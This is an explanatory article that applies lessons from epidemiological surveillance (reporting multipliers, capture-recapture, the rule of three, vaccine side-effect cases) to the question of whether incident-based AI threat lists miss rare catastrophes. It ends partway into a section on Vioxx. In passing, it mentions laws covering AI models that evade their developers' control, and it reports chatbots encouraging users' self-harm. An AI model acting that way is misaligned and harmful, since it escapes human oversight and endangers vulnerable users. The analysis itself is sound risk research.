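# Incident-based AI threat lists and the rare catastrophic failures they miss

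## Incident records, threat lists and two kinds of surveillance

An AI threat list, or threat taxonomy, is a set of named categories of danger from artificial intelligence, such as fraud, discrimination or help with building weapons. Companies, regulators and researchers use these lists to decide what to guard against. Many of the lists are based on incident records, which depend on someone noticing a harm, someone reporting it, and an editor categorizing it. Public health agencies record disease in much the same way, and epidemiologists have studied closely which cases those records miss. Their work is relevant to the worry that an AI threat list compiled from past harms will leave out rare but very large failures.

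Some harms enter the public record almost automatically. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A crossing guard and other children were nearby, and Waymo was under a federal order to report. The company told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) the same day and filed the formal report five days later, when the agency also opened an investigation, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

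When a chatbot worsens a user's mental health crisis, there is no wreck or bystander to reveal the harm, and the person harmed may never suspect that the software contributed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so roughly 600,000 people a week would have such signs. The figure doesn't show how often the chatbot made things worse. OpenAI could make its estimate only because it examined its own users' conversations, and it warns that conversations this rare are hard to detect and measure.

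### Incidents, near misses and exposure

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when a driverless taxi stops an inch short of a child. Writers disagree about whether near misses are also incidents. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries), Perset and Aranda (2024) use "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm and class near misses as "AI hazards". In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count both as incidents and note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The same year's news will therefore yield different incident totals under the two definitions.

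Exposure is the number of times the harm could have occurred, such as the number of doses given, miles driven or conversations held. For most AI harms, nobody outside the companies knows this number.

### Passive and active surveillance

Epidemiologists call the systematic counting of cases surveillance, and they distinguish two ways of doing it. In passive surveillance, as Murray and Cohen describe it in *Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2016), doctors and clinics send reports to a public health agency, whose staff check the data but do not look for cases themselves. In active surveillance, the staff telephone or visit hospitals to find cases, or search medical records for patients who fit the definition of a case.

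Surveillance can be passive even when the law requires reporting. Murray and Cohen give the example of notifiable diseases, which doctors must report by law, and the Waymo crash reached NHTSA the same way. OpenAI's estimate, by contrast, came from active surveillance.

Passive systems are cheap, but they miss cases. CDC's *Chapter 19*, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's guidance on vaccine-preventable diseases, puts the completeness of reporting for many common notifiable diseases between 6% and 90%, a range that comes from a 1988 review. A system's sensitivity is the share of true cases it finds. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* (van Lier, McDonald and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways that cases are missed. Under-ascertainment means that a sick person never contacts a health service, while under-reporting means that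 the person does, but the doctor gets the diagnosis wrong or nobody reports the case. Where specialists can estimate how many cases are missed, they scale up the reported number by a multiplication factor.

Active surveillance finds more cases than passive surveillance, but health departments mostly run it for short periods, such as during an outbreak or a flu season, because it is more expensive and, according to the CDC chapter, has a low yield when a disease is uncommon. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to search for rare AI failures. Polio is an exception. Because the aim is eradication, health workers try to find every case by looking for people with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limpness of the limbs that has other causes besides polio and is therefore easier to find than polio itself.

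Active surveillance of AI can include surveys, searches of company logs, sampling and testing. Including testing makes the term broader than it is in epidemiology, where a health department looks for cases that already exist. An AI developer can also try to provoke failures in the laboratory that have never occurred among users.

### What a count of incidents is made of

The number of incidents that a record should contain is a product of three factors:

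**expected recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate per exposure × probability that a harm enters the record**

Suppose that people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, that one conversation in 100,000 does harm, and that 5% of the harms reach a public database. There are then 100 harms and, on average, five entries. The next year there are ten entries. Any of these changes would account for it:

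| | Conversations | Harm rate | Chance of entering the record | Harms | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| A more harmful chatbot | 10 million | 2 in 100,000 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| More attention | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |

In the last row nothing has changed except that more people are watching.

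NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the order under which Waymo filed, carries a similar warning about the agency's own crash data. A carmaker whose vehicles send back detailed data may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more. NHTSA does not adjust the counts for miles driven because companies don't have to report mileage.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the factors separately for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and about 12 million in 2025. The conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure therefore tripled, while the harm rate fell from about 60% to about 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection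 built mainly from news reports, rose from two to 12. Someone who saw only this sixfold rise might well have concluded that each conversation was becoming more dangerous.

The estimates are uncertain. They extend OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, and the researchers' own uncertainty model gives only about a 59% chance that exposure rose while the harm rate fell. The database and the estimate also count somewhat different things. Of the 12 database entries, six concern individual people who harmed themselves or thought of it, three describe safety tests and three are composite stories. The 4 million are inadequate replies, most of which may have had no lasting effect. Even so, the estimate could be much too high and still far exceed the database's 12 entries.

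The probability that a harm enters the incident record can be so small because the harm must pass several filters, and the probabilities of passing each one multiply. Mengesha and colleagues list six: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must exist and survive, that record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If each filter lets through 80% of what reaches it, about 26% of harms enter the incident record. If each lets through 50%, fewer than 2% do.

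A low probability of reporting distorts trends less than totals. If the probability stays the same from year to year, it cancels out when years are compared, which is why the CDC still regards incomplete disease reports as useful for trends when their completeness is steady. A scandal or a new reporting law would change the probability and make the years less comparable.

### Why a threat can be absent from a record

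An empty category in an incident record has three possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

**The harm happened and nobody recorded it.** The chatbot conversations are the obvious example. Exposure and the harm rate are both above zero, but cases are lost at the filters before they reach the records.

Some harms are too rare to have happened yet. If a system fails disastrously once in 10 million uses and has been used a million times, the expected number of disasters so far is 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance that there have been none. Rabies in the Netherlands was similarly rare. Dutch authorities registered one case in 2008 and none in 2007, 2009, 2010 or 2011, and van Lier and colleagues saw no need to correct the figures upward. There were probably no cases in those other four years, but the risk remained.

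**The conditions for the harm do not exist.** Before any AI model could give expert help with a biological weapon, the harm rate for that threat was zero however many people used the models. Somebody may also have removed the conditions. The Netherlands had no polio in any of the five years, which van Lier and colleagues credit to the national vaccination programme. A category of AI harm may likewise be empty because a safeguard works, and dropping the safeguard because the category is empty would be a mistake.

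Better reporting makes a harm more likely to be recorded but doesn't change the other two factors, so it helps only with harms that have already happened. For the failure that occurs once in 10 million uses, raising the chance of recording from 5% to 100% raises the expected number of entries after a million uses from 0.005 to 0.1, so the category will most likely still be empty. If the conditions for a failure are missing, the expected number of entries is zero under any reporting scheme. Reporting near misses solves part of the problem, since they can be much more common than disasters, but it still captures only failures that have nearly happened.

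The empty category alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. The correct explanation can also change without any new entry in the record, since the release of a more capable model may make a previously impossible harm possible but rare.

### How a rare category can dominate expected harm

Whether an omission matters depends on expected harm, which is the expected number of events multiplied by the harm from each. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that one in ten harms from bad advice is recorded, while a mass-casualty failure always would be.

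| | Expected events a year | People harmed per event | Expected people harmed a year | Entries after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Mass-casualty failure | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | none, with 90% probability |

The category that accounts for ten-elevenths of the expected harm has probably contributed nothing to the record. But this result depends on the disaster having a yearly chance of one in 100. If the chance is one in 1,000, the two categories have equal expected harm, and if it is one in 10,000, bad advice has ten times the expected harm of the disaster. Experience is little help in choosing between these figures, because ten years without a disaster has a probability of 90% if the yearly chance is one in 100 and 99% if it is one in 1,000.

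High severity per case is also not enough to make a rare threat more harmful overall than a common one. Van Lier and colleagues measured disease in years of healthy life lost to early death or disability. For every hundred infections, giardia, a gut parasite, took 0.2 such years and rabies took 5,081. Yet the Netherlands had about 79,000 giardia infections a year and one rabies case in five years, so giardia did more damage in total, with roughly 160 healthy years lost annually against 10 for rabies. A rabies case kills only one patient, whereas the argument for attention to rare AI failures depends on single events doing enough harm to outweigh their rarity. Arithmetic alone can't establish that such events are possible.

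"Catastrophic" here means that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. These thresholds come from California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful models. The law's own definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is narrower because it counts such harm only when a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A fault in hospital software that killed 60 patients at once would count as catastrophic here but would probably fall outside the law's definition.

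Cooley's legal commentary *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's legislators first set their threshold at 100 or more people and then lowered it to more than 50. Illinois's SB 315 has the same figures as California's. Perset and Aranda define an "AI disaster" without a number, as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They also allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one. Under California's wording, 60 deaths after 60 separate chatbot conversations would not count, because no single incident caused them.

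It is unclear whether lists built from incidents neglect rare catastrophes, and whether active search does better. Those who write a threat list can add a category with no recorded incidents. California's legislators did something close to that when they included weapons and loss of control in a statute, citing "concern" about what advanced systems could do. Active search can find hidden cases, but it is expensive and, according to the CDC, has a low yield when cases are few. Testing can reveal failures that have never happened, but only if someone has thought of them.

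## Notifiable diseases: estimating the cases that were never reported

Epidemiologists use a surveillance pyramid to estimate how many cases a reported count leaves out. Everyone who caught the infection is at the base, and the cases known to the national agency are at the tip. Each level includes only some of the people from the level below, much as only some AI harms pass each filter on the way to a database.

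### The surveillance pyramid

An infection enters the official count only if the infected person develops symptoms, seeks care, gets tested and is correctly diagnosed, and the case is then reported. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, explain why some infected people never seek care. Those without symptoms don't know they are infected. Those with mild symptoms often wait to get better, and cost, stigma or distance keeps others from seeing a doctor.

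Some cases go unreported even after the patient sees a doctor. Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia caught by inhaling water droplets that contain *Legionella* bacteria, looks like any other pneumonia until a laboratory identifies it. Jacquinet, Denis and colleagues (2015), in *Legionnaires’ disease*, note that doctors often give antibiotics at once and, if the patient recovers, see no need to look for the cause. When they do order a test, it is usually a urine test that detects only the most common type of the bacterium. This test finds about 79% of cases, according to the evidence review in *Legionella Pneumonia in the Molecular Diagnostics Era*. A doctor who gets a positive result may still not know that the law requires a report, or may assume that a colleague will send it. In a French survey cited by Jacquinet and colleagues, 16% of the doctors who knew about the duty refused to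 report.

A stricter reporting law can reduce under-reporting, which happens inside the health service, but not under-ascertainment, which happens when infected people never reach the health service. Studies define under-ascertainment differently. Gibbons and colleagues include infected people who never feel ill, whereas van Lier and colleagues count only people with symptoms, so a multiplier from one study may not fit another.

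The multiplier follows from the pyramid. Let p₁ be the share of infected people who pass the first step, p₂ the share of those who then pass the second, and so on. The reported count is the number of infections multiplied by all these shares. To get back from reports to infections, one divides by the same product:

**multiplication factor = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)**

Gibbons and colleagues give an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and the health service reports 55% of those who do. Multiplying these rates shows that 29.7% of infections are reported, so each report represents about 3.4 infections and 1,000 reports imply roughly 3,400. An estimate of only the people who fell ill would leave out the first rate and multiply reports by about 3.0.

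### Legionnaires' disease in Belgium

*The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* (Fastl, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to three Belgian lists of patients: notifications that doctors must send by law, weekly results from a group of volunteer laboratories, and samples confirmed by a national reference centre. Removing duplicates by matching birth date, postcode and sex left 280 cases for 2017.

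They then estimated how many people with the disease sought care, went to hospital, had a test, tested positive and appeared on a list. The combined factor was 9.55, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 8.66 to 10.59. Multiplying 280 by 9.55 gives 2,674 cases, with an interval of 2,425 to 2,965. The three lists together therefore included about one case in ten.

Very little of the gap came from doctors and laboratories failing to report cases they had diagnosed. In their supplement, *Results of the Capture-Recapture Study*, the researchers compared the three lists and estimated that only 21 diagnosed patients were missing from all of them. The lists held 280 of about 301 diagnosed cases, so correcting for unreported diagnoses multiplies the count by only 1.08. Even if every diagnosed case had been reported, almost 2,400 people would have remained uncounted.

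Testing was the most influential step, accounting for 44% of the overall factor. Nobody had recorded how often Belgian doctors tested patients who had legionnaires' disease, so the researchers assumed the rate was the same as for other hospital patients with bacterial pneumonia. Doctors may test more often when they suspect *Legionella*, in which case 2,674 is too high, and the uncertainty interval doesn't cover that error.

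The estimate has some outside support. It implies that legionnaires' disease causes about 3.3% of the pneumonia cases in Belgian hospital records, close to the 3.8% that a German study found by testing pneumonia patients for the bacterium. But an earlier Europe-wide project put the rate at 3.4 cases per 100,000 people, about a seventh of the Belgian figure of 23.6. Fastl and colleagues think the disease may have become more common since then, but they also point to the project's method, which applied three multipliers, based on French and German studies, to all of Europe.

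A multiplier can also go out of date. Belgium's national health insurer began paying for the urine test in hospitals in September 2016, and reported cases rose from 191 in 2015 to 280 in 2017. Sciensano, the Belgian public health institute, now receives 300 to 350 reports a year and thinks the increase is most likely due to more testing for *Legionella*. Multiplying the recent counts by 9.55 would mistake the effect of better testing for a rise in disease.

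### Comparing salmonella in three countries

Differences in testing also distort comparisons between countries. According to *Diagnostic testing intensity for Legionnaires’ disease*, a Danish analysis, EU countries share a definition of legionnaires' disease but report very different rates, probably because some have better surveillance than others.

For salmonella, a gut infection that people mostly catch from food, the comparison had financial stakes because Sweden runs a strict and expensive control programme. In *Estimation of the Expected Change in Domestic Human Salmonella Cases in Sweden*, Wahlström, Sternberg Lewerin and colleagues (2014) estimated what would happen if the country relaxed its programme to Danish or Dutch standards. Sweden had the highest rate of the three countries by reported counts, which would suggest that it had little to lose. The table uses their counts and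 one of their sets of multipliers, and the last two rows show the resulting products.

| 2010 | Sweden | Denmark | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 3,609 | 1,598 | 2,291 |
| Reported cases per 100,000 people | 38 | 29 | 14 |
| Multiplier | 6.7 | 10 | 16.6 |
| Estimated cases | 24,200 | 16,000 | 38,000 |
| Estimated cases per 100,000 people | 257 | 287 | 228 |

Sweden's reported rate was almost three times the Dutch rate. Multiplying the reported rates to account for unreported cases brings the two within about 13% of each other, and Denmark then has the highest rate.

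The reported counts also include infections caught abroad. Only 23% of Sweden's reported cases were infected in Sweden, while 55% of Denmark's and 90% of the Netherlands' were infected at home. If the same multipliers apply to infections caught at home, the estimates are about 60 per 100,000 in Sweden, 157 in Denmark and 206 in the Netherlands. Swedish food then looks much safer than Danish or Dutch food, the opposite of what the raw counts suggest.

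The multipliers are uncertain. The Swedish one came from a reconstructed pyramid, but specialists at the national institutes supplied the Danish and Dutch ones by email. The Danish specialist gave a range of 5 to 20, which would put Denmark's estimated rate between 144 and 575. Wahlström and colleagues rejected the result for the Netherlands as unrealistically low, because it implied that Sweden would have slightly fewer cases under Dutch controls even though other evidence showed higher exposure among the Dutch. They also dropped the other results they considered unrealistic, but kept the Danish result based on the multipliers in the table and used it as the low end of their range for Denmark. They concluded that Sweden would have had about 900 to 2,400 more reported home-caught cases in 2010 under Danish controls and 6,400 to 8,400 more under Dutch ones.

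### Ways to estimate the missing cases

Gibbons and colleagues collected multipliers for salmonella and for campylobacter, another gut infection, from published studies in Europe and four rich countries elsewhere. The studies used several methods, each with weaknesses.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Community survey | A representative sample of people who answer questions about illness and, ideally, give samples | Some groups are hard to reach, people misremember, and a telephone interview can't identify the germ |
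| Antibody survey | Blood samples and knowledge of how fast antibodies fade | Old infections can look like new ones, and vaccination can look like infection |
| Returning travellers | Counts of trips abroad and of infections among people coming home | Travellers behave differently from residents, and many recover before they get home |
| Capture–recapture | At least two lists of patients that researchers can match | Nobody who stayed away from the health service is on any list, and the lists may be linked |
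| Pyramid reconstruction | A probability for every step | Small errors multiply, and the same missing cases may count twice |

The second British study of infectious intestinal disease shows what a good community survey involves. Participants answered an email or postcard every week about diarrhoea and vomiting, and those who had been ill were asked for a stool sample. The study estimated a salmonella multiplier of 4.7, but even with this much effort, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 18.2, a fifteenfold range.

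The multiplier used to estimate true cases from reported ones can depend more on the method than on the country. For salmonella in the United Kingdom, two community studies gave multipliers of 3.2 and 4.7, two traveller studies gave 4.3 and 7.3, and a pyramid reconstruction gave 40. For Portugal, one traveller study gave 378 and another 2,083. Some traveller studies gave multipliers below one for Nordic countries, which would mean that doctors had reported more cases than existed.

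Pyramid reconstructions compound small errors because they multiply the estimates for each step. If researchers believe that 60% of cases pass each of five steps, they multiply the reported cases by about 13. If the true share is 50%, they should multiply by 32. Kretzschmar, Mangen and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *New Methodology for Estimating the Burden of Infectious Diseases in Europe* that for most diseases they had only rough estimates of the ratio of reported to unreported cases.

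A single multiplier also hides how much under-reporting varies with severity. An Australian study that Gibbons and colleagues include put the salmonella multiplier at 143 for diarrhoea without blood that lasted a day or two, and at 1.8 for bloody diarrhoea that lasted five days or more. The same reporting system therefore recorded over half of the worst cases and fewer than 1% of the mildest. This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophes, since severe harms are the least likely to go unnoticed once they happen. But catastrophes are also rare, and Gibbons and colleagues note that under-reporting may be greater for rare diseases.

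### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture comes from ecology. A biologist catches some animals, marks them, lets them go and later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the population. Epidemiologists use lists of patients in place of batches of animals. If the first list has n₁ people, the second has n₂ and m people are on both, the estimated total is:

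**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Jacquinet and colleagues used the method for legionnaires' disease in Wallonia, the southern part of Belgium, in 2012. Doctors had notified 29 cases. The researchers contacted every acute hospital's laboratory and found 40 cases, 26 of which had also been notified. The formula gives 29 × 40 ÷ 26, or about 45 cases in total. The two lists contained 43 different patients, so about two patients were on neither. The notifications covered 65% of the estimated total.

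This works only if being on one list doesn't change a patient's chance of being on the other. Suppose there are 100 patients and each list has 50 of them. If the lists are independent, about 25 patients will be on both, and the formula correctly gives 100. If sicker patients are more likely to be on both lists, the overlap might be 40, and the formula gives only 63. If the lists tend to catch different patients, the overlap might be 10, and the formula gives 250. In Wallonia, the laboratories that supplied the second list were themselves required to notify cases, so Jacquinet and colleagues warn that their total may be too low.

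In the Belgian lists for 2017, for example, the volunteer laboratories had 204 cases and the reference centre had 51, with 42 on both. The formula gives about 248 cases from these two lists, fewer than the 280 recorded across all three lists. This is probably because the reference centre examines samples sent in by clinical laboratories, so its cases had often passed through the volunteer laboratories. With a third list, researchers can look for such links and allow for them, as Fastl and colleagues did with a statistical model.

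Independent lists would still miss anyone whom no doctor had diagnosed, so capture–recapture can estimate how many diagnosed cases went unreported, but not how many cases were never diagnosed. The Walloon total amounts to 12.7 cases per million people, whereas the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control had calculated an expected rate of 103 per million by assuming that *Legionella* causes 4% of pneumonia.

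### Testing people whether or not they felt ill

To count the infections at the base of the pyramid, researchers have to sample the population itself. This is a strong form of active surveillance, because it can count infected people who never noticed anything or saw a doctor.

For salmonella, researchers took blood samples from cross-sections of the population in eight European countries. An infection leaves antibodies that fade over time, so the researchers could estimate the rate of new infections from the antibody levels in the samples. Wahlström and colleagues put the number of infections per reported case at 134 in Sweden, 289 in Denmark and 1,064 in the Netherlands.

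Applied to the 2010 counts, these ratios imply about 5,100 infections per 100,000 people in Sweden, 8,300 in Denmark and 14,600 in the Netherlands, the reverse of the order in reported cases. Across the eight countries, those with more infections tended, if anything, to report fewer cases. The antibody results agreed with a separate measure, the risk of salmonella among Swedes returning from each country, so they are less likely to be an artifact of the blood tests.

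The ratios are far larger than the multipliers of 6.7, 10 and 16.6 partly because they count all infections, including many that caused no illness. They also rest on a curve of how antibodies fade, based on Danish data, which may overstate infections in countries where people often catch salmonella. Wahlström and colleagues want more research on how the antibody figures relate to the true number of cases.

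Surveys of this kind work because salmonella infections are common. If only one person in a million has an infection, a survey of 10,000 people will find 0.01 cases on average.

### Multiplying zero

Multipliers have a similar problem with rare events. With a factor of 9.55, as for legionnaires' disease in Belgium, each case has roughly a 10% chance of being reported. Ten cases would produce no reports about a third of the time, and the estimate would be zero. A single report would raise it to nearly ten. Capture–recapture doesn't help either, because it relies on overlap between lists, which empty lists don't have.

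Doctors in the Netherlands reported about 40 measles cases a year between 2007 and 2011, and van Lier and colleagues used a multiplier of 11 to 15 to estimate 518 infections a year. For diphtheria and polio, which had no reports in those years, they listed no multiplier and estimated zero infections. That is probably correct given the Dutch vaccination programme, but any multiplier times zero is zero, so the estimate would have been zero even if cases had gone unreported.

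## Drug and vaccine side effects: which rare harms voluntary reports catch

Researchers can correct a count of salmonella cases with a multiplication factor because doctors already know what salmonella is, but a new drug or vaccine may cause a harm that nobody knows exists. Regulators look for side effects in clinical trials and, once the product is on sale, in reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Those reports miss most side effects, but they have exposed some that were too rare for a trial to find.

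### Why trials miss rare harms

Iskander, Miller and colleagues write in *Vaccine Safety Post-marketing Surveillance*, a CDC training course, that even the largest vaccine trials before licensing, with more than 10,000 people, are too small to assess rare but serious side effects. When a trial finds no cases of a harm, the rule of three gives the highest rate at which that harm could still plausibly occur.

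Suppose that each of n people has the same chance p of a side effect, independently of the others, and that none of them gets it. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which the probability falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

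**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For a trial of 10,000 people with no cases, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or about one in 3,300. If 4 million people then took the product, as many as 1,200 could suffer a side effect that never appeared in the trial. A trial would need 3 million participants and no cases to lower the bound to one in a million.

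*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. In these series, no patient had died or lost a limb because a surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

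The bound is a worst case and can be a poor estimate of the actual risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from the 1983 paper in which 167 patients receive a new dye for X-ray images and none has a serious reaction. The rule gives a bound of 1.8%. But the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and anyone who expected the new one to be roughly similar would get a much lower bound. Winkler and colleagues calculate a 95% bound of 0.11% from one such expectation.

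A worst-case figure can also mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper bound as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was about 2%. It was about 5% with the researchers' best estimate of that rate, so the worst-case figure made the danger to her look smaller.

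The rule also depends on conditions that trials often don't meet. Any side effect must appear while the researchers are still watching, and the participants must resemble the people who will later use the product. Iskander and colleagues point out that trials can miss harms that appear after a long delay, or that affect groups the trial included few or none of, such as pregnant women. And the rule applies only when the trial finds no cases. If people also get the same illness for other reasons, both halves of the trial will have some cases, and the researchers have to detect a difference between them.

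### How many side effects go unreported

The main American system for voluntary reports about vaccines is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up in 1990. Anyone may send in a report without showing that the vaccine caused the illness, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. VAERS is a passive system, although staff follow up serious reports.

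Most side effects never reach systems like this. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many the reporting system had received. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. Serious reactions often went unreported too. In general practice, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was still 95% for serious reactions. In the 19 studies that each followed a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

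*The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events* (Rosenthal and Chen, 1995) estimated sensitivity by dividing the rate at which people reported a vaccine side effect by its rate in controlled studies. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues) later collected the earlier results and made similar estimates for anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

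| Harm | Share of cases reported to VAERS |
|---|---|
| Paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% |
| Bowel obstruction after the RotaShield vaccine | 47% |
| Anaphylaxis after seven different vaccines | 13% to 76% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after three different vaccines | 12% to 64% |
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | under 1% |

Paralysis from polio is severe and easy to recognise, and in a country without wild polio it has few likely causes other than the vaccine. A rash is mild and could come from almost anything. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because between these extremes sensitivity varies widely for the same illness. Among men aged 17 to 44 who had the 2009 swine flu vaccine, VAERS received 3.35 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million vaccinated in the US military and 0.93 per million among civilians. Miller and colleagues suggest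 that the military's reporting policy may account for its higher rate.

Some of these percentages are also unreliable. The 64% for Guillain-Barré syndrome is for the human papillomavirus vaccine, and the "true" rate used to calculate it is based on a single case in about 2.8 million doses. One more case would have halved the estimate to 32%.

Even a severe and distinctive illness may go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. A Canadian study described in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* found 674 episodes over six years, and doctors had reported only 4% of them to the national programme.

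Still, 4% of 674 is about 27 reports. If they had all named one new drug, regulators would have had good reason to investigate. To estimate how often a harm occurs, regulators need reports of most cases, or at least of a known share of them. But they may need only a handful of reports to notice that the harm exists, if those reports stand out from what would have happened anyway.

### RotaShield and bowel obstruction

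On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, an oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 in the comparison group had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert as a possible reaction, and the CDC's vaccine advisers asked for surveillance after licensing. The people reviewing reports of side effects therefore knew to look for intussusception.

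By 7 July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, 14 of them spontaneous. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, compared them with the number expected by chance. Before the vaccine existed, infants in New York were hospitalized with the condition at a rate of 51 per 100,000 a year. Doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses by June, and counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years. At the New York rate, about 15 cases would occur in that time even if the vaccine were harmless, and VAERS had 11 comparable reports.

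So the count by itself was no higher than expected by chance. It caused concern because the CDC knew that reporting was incomplete. If VAERS received 47% of cases, as later estimated, the 11 reports represented about 23 cases. The pattern was also suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and VAERS had received only three reports of intussusception after any vaccine before RotaShield, according to Zhou, Pool and colleagues in *Surveillance for Safety After Immunization*. Neither point was conclusive, since people are more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination.

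The CDC then turned to active surveillance. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, researchers searched hospital diagnoses and records of barium enemas, which doctors use to diagnose and treat the condition. They found nine cases, three in vaccinated infants. The estimated risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times normal, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, researchers found 18 cases, five in vaccinated infants, and a similar rate in the week after a dose. Neither search was large enough to settle the question. But the three weak sources all suggested a higher risk, so on 16 July 1999 the CDC recommended postponing further vaccination, and the manufacturer stopped distribution.

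A much larger study settled the question by comparing more than 400 children in 19 states who had had intussusception with children who had not. *Intussusception, Infection, and Immunization* (Kombo, Gerber and colleagues, 2001) reports the study's preliminary finding that the odds of intussusception were about 25 times as high three to seven days after a first dose. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) estimates that a national programme would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused only one or two cases in the original trials.

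### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine and unusual clots

The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine caused a much rarer harm, and regulators acted on fewer reports. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April the CDC and FDA recommended pausing its use after six women aged 18 to 48 developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Their symptoms began six to 13 days after vaccination. According to the agencies' joint statement, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, which works out to less than one reported case per million doses.

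Six reports were enough because clots in the brain rarely occur together with a shortage of platelets, which normally makes people bleed. Almost no such cases would have been expected without the vaccine. Iskander and colleagues write that, in general, the rarer an illness is among unvaccinated people, the fewer cases are needed to establish a cause.

American doctors had also received a warning on 7 April, when the European Medicines Agency linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. The pause served partly to tell doctors how to recognise and treat the condition, because heparin, the usual drug for clots, could make it worse. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April, when they knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses, and added a warning to the vaccine.

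No feasible trial would have measured this risk. By the rule of three, even a trial with a million participants and no cases would be consistent with a rate as high as three per million.

### Vioxx and heart attacks

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold mainly for arthritis, caused harm far more often than either vaccine, yet it stayed on the American market from May 1999 to September 2004. Its users were often middle-aged or old, and many would have had heart attacks without the drug. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller, and could not tell from the heart attack itself whether the drug had caused it.

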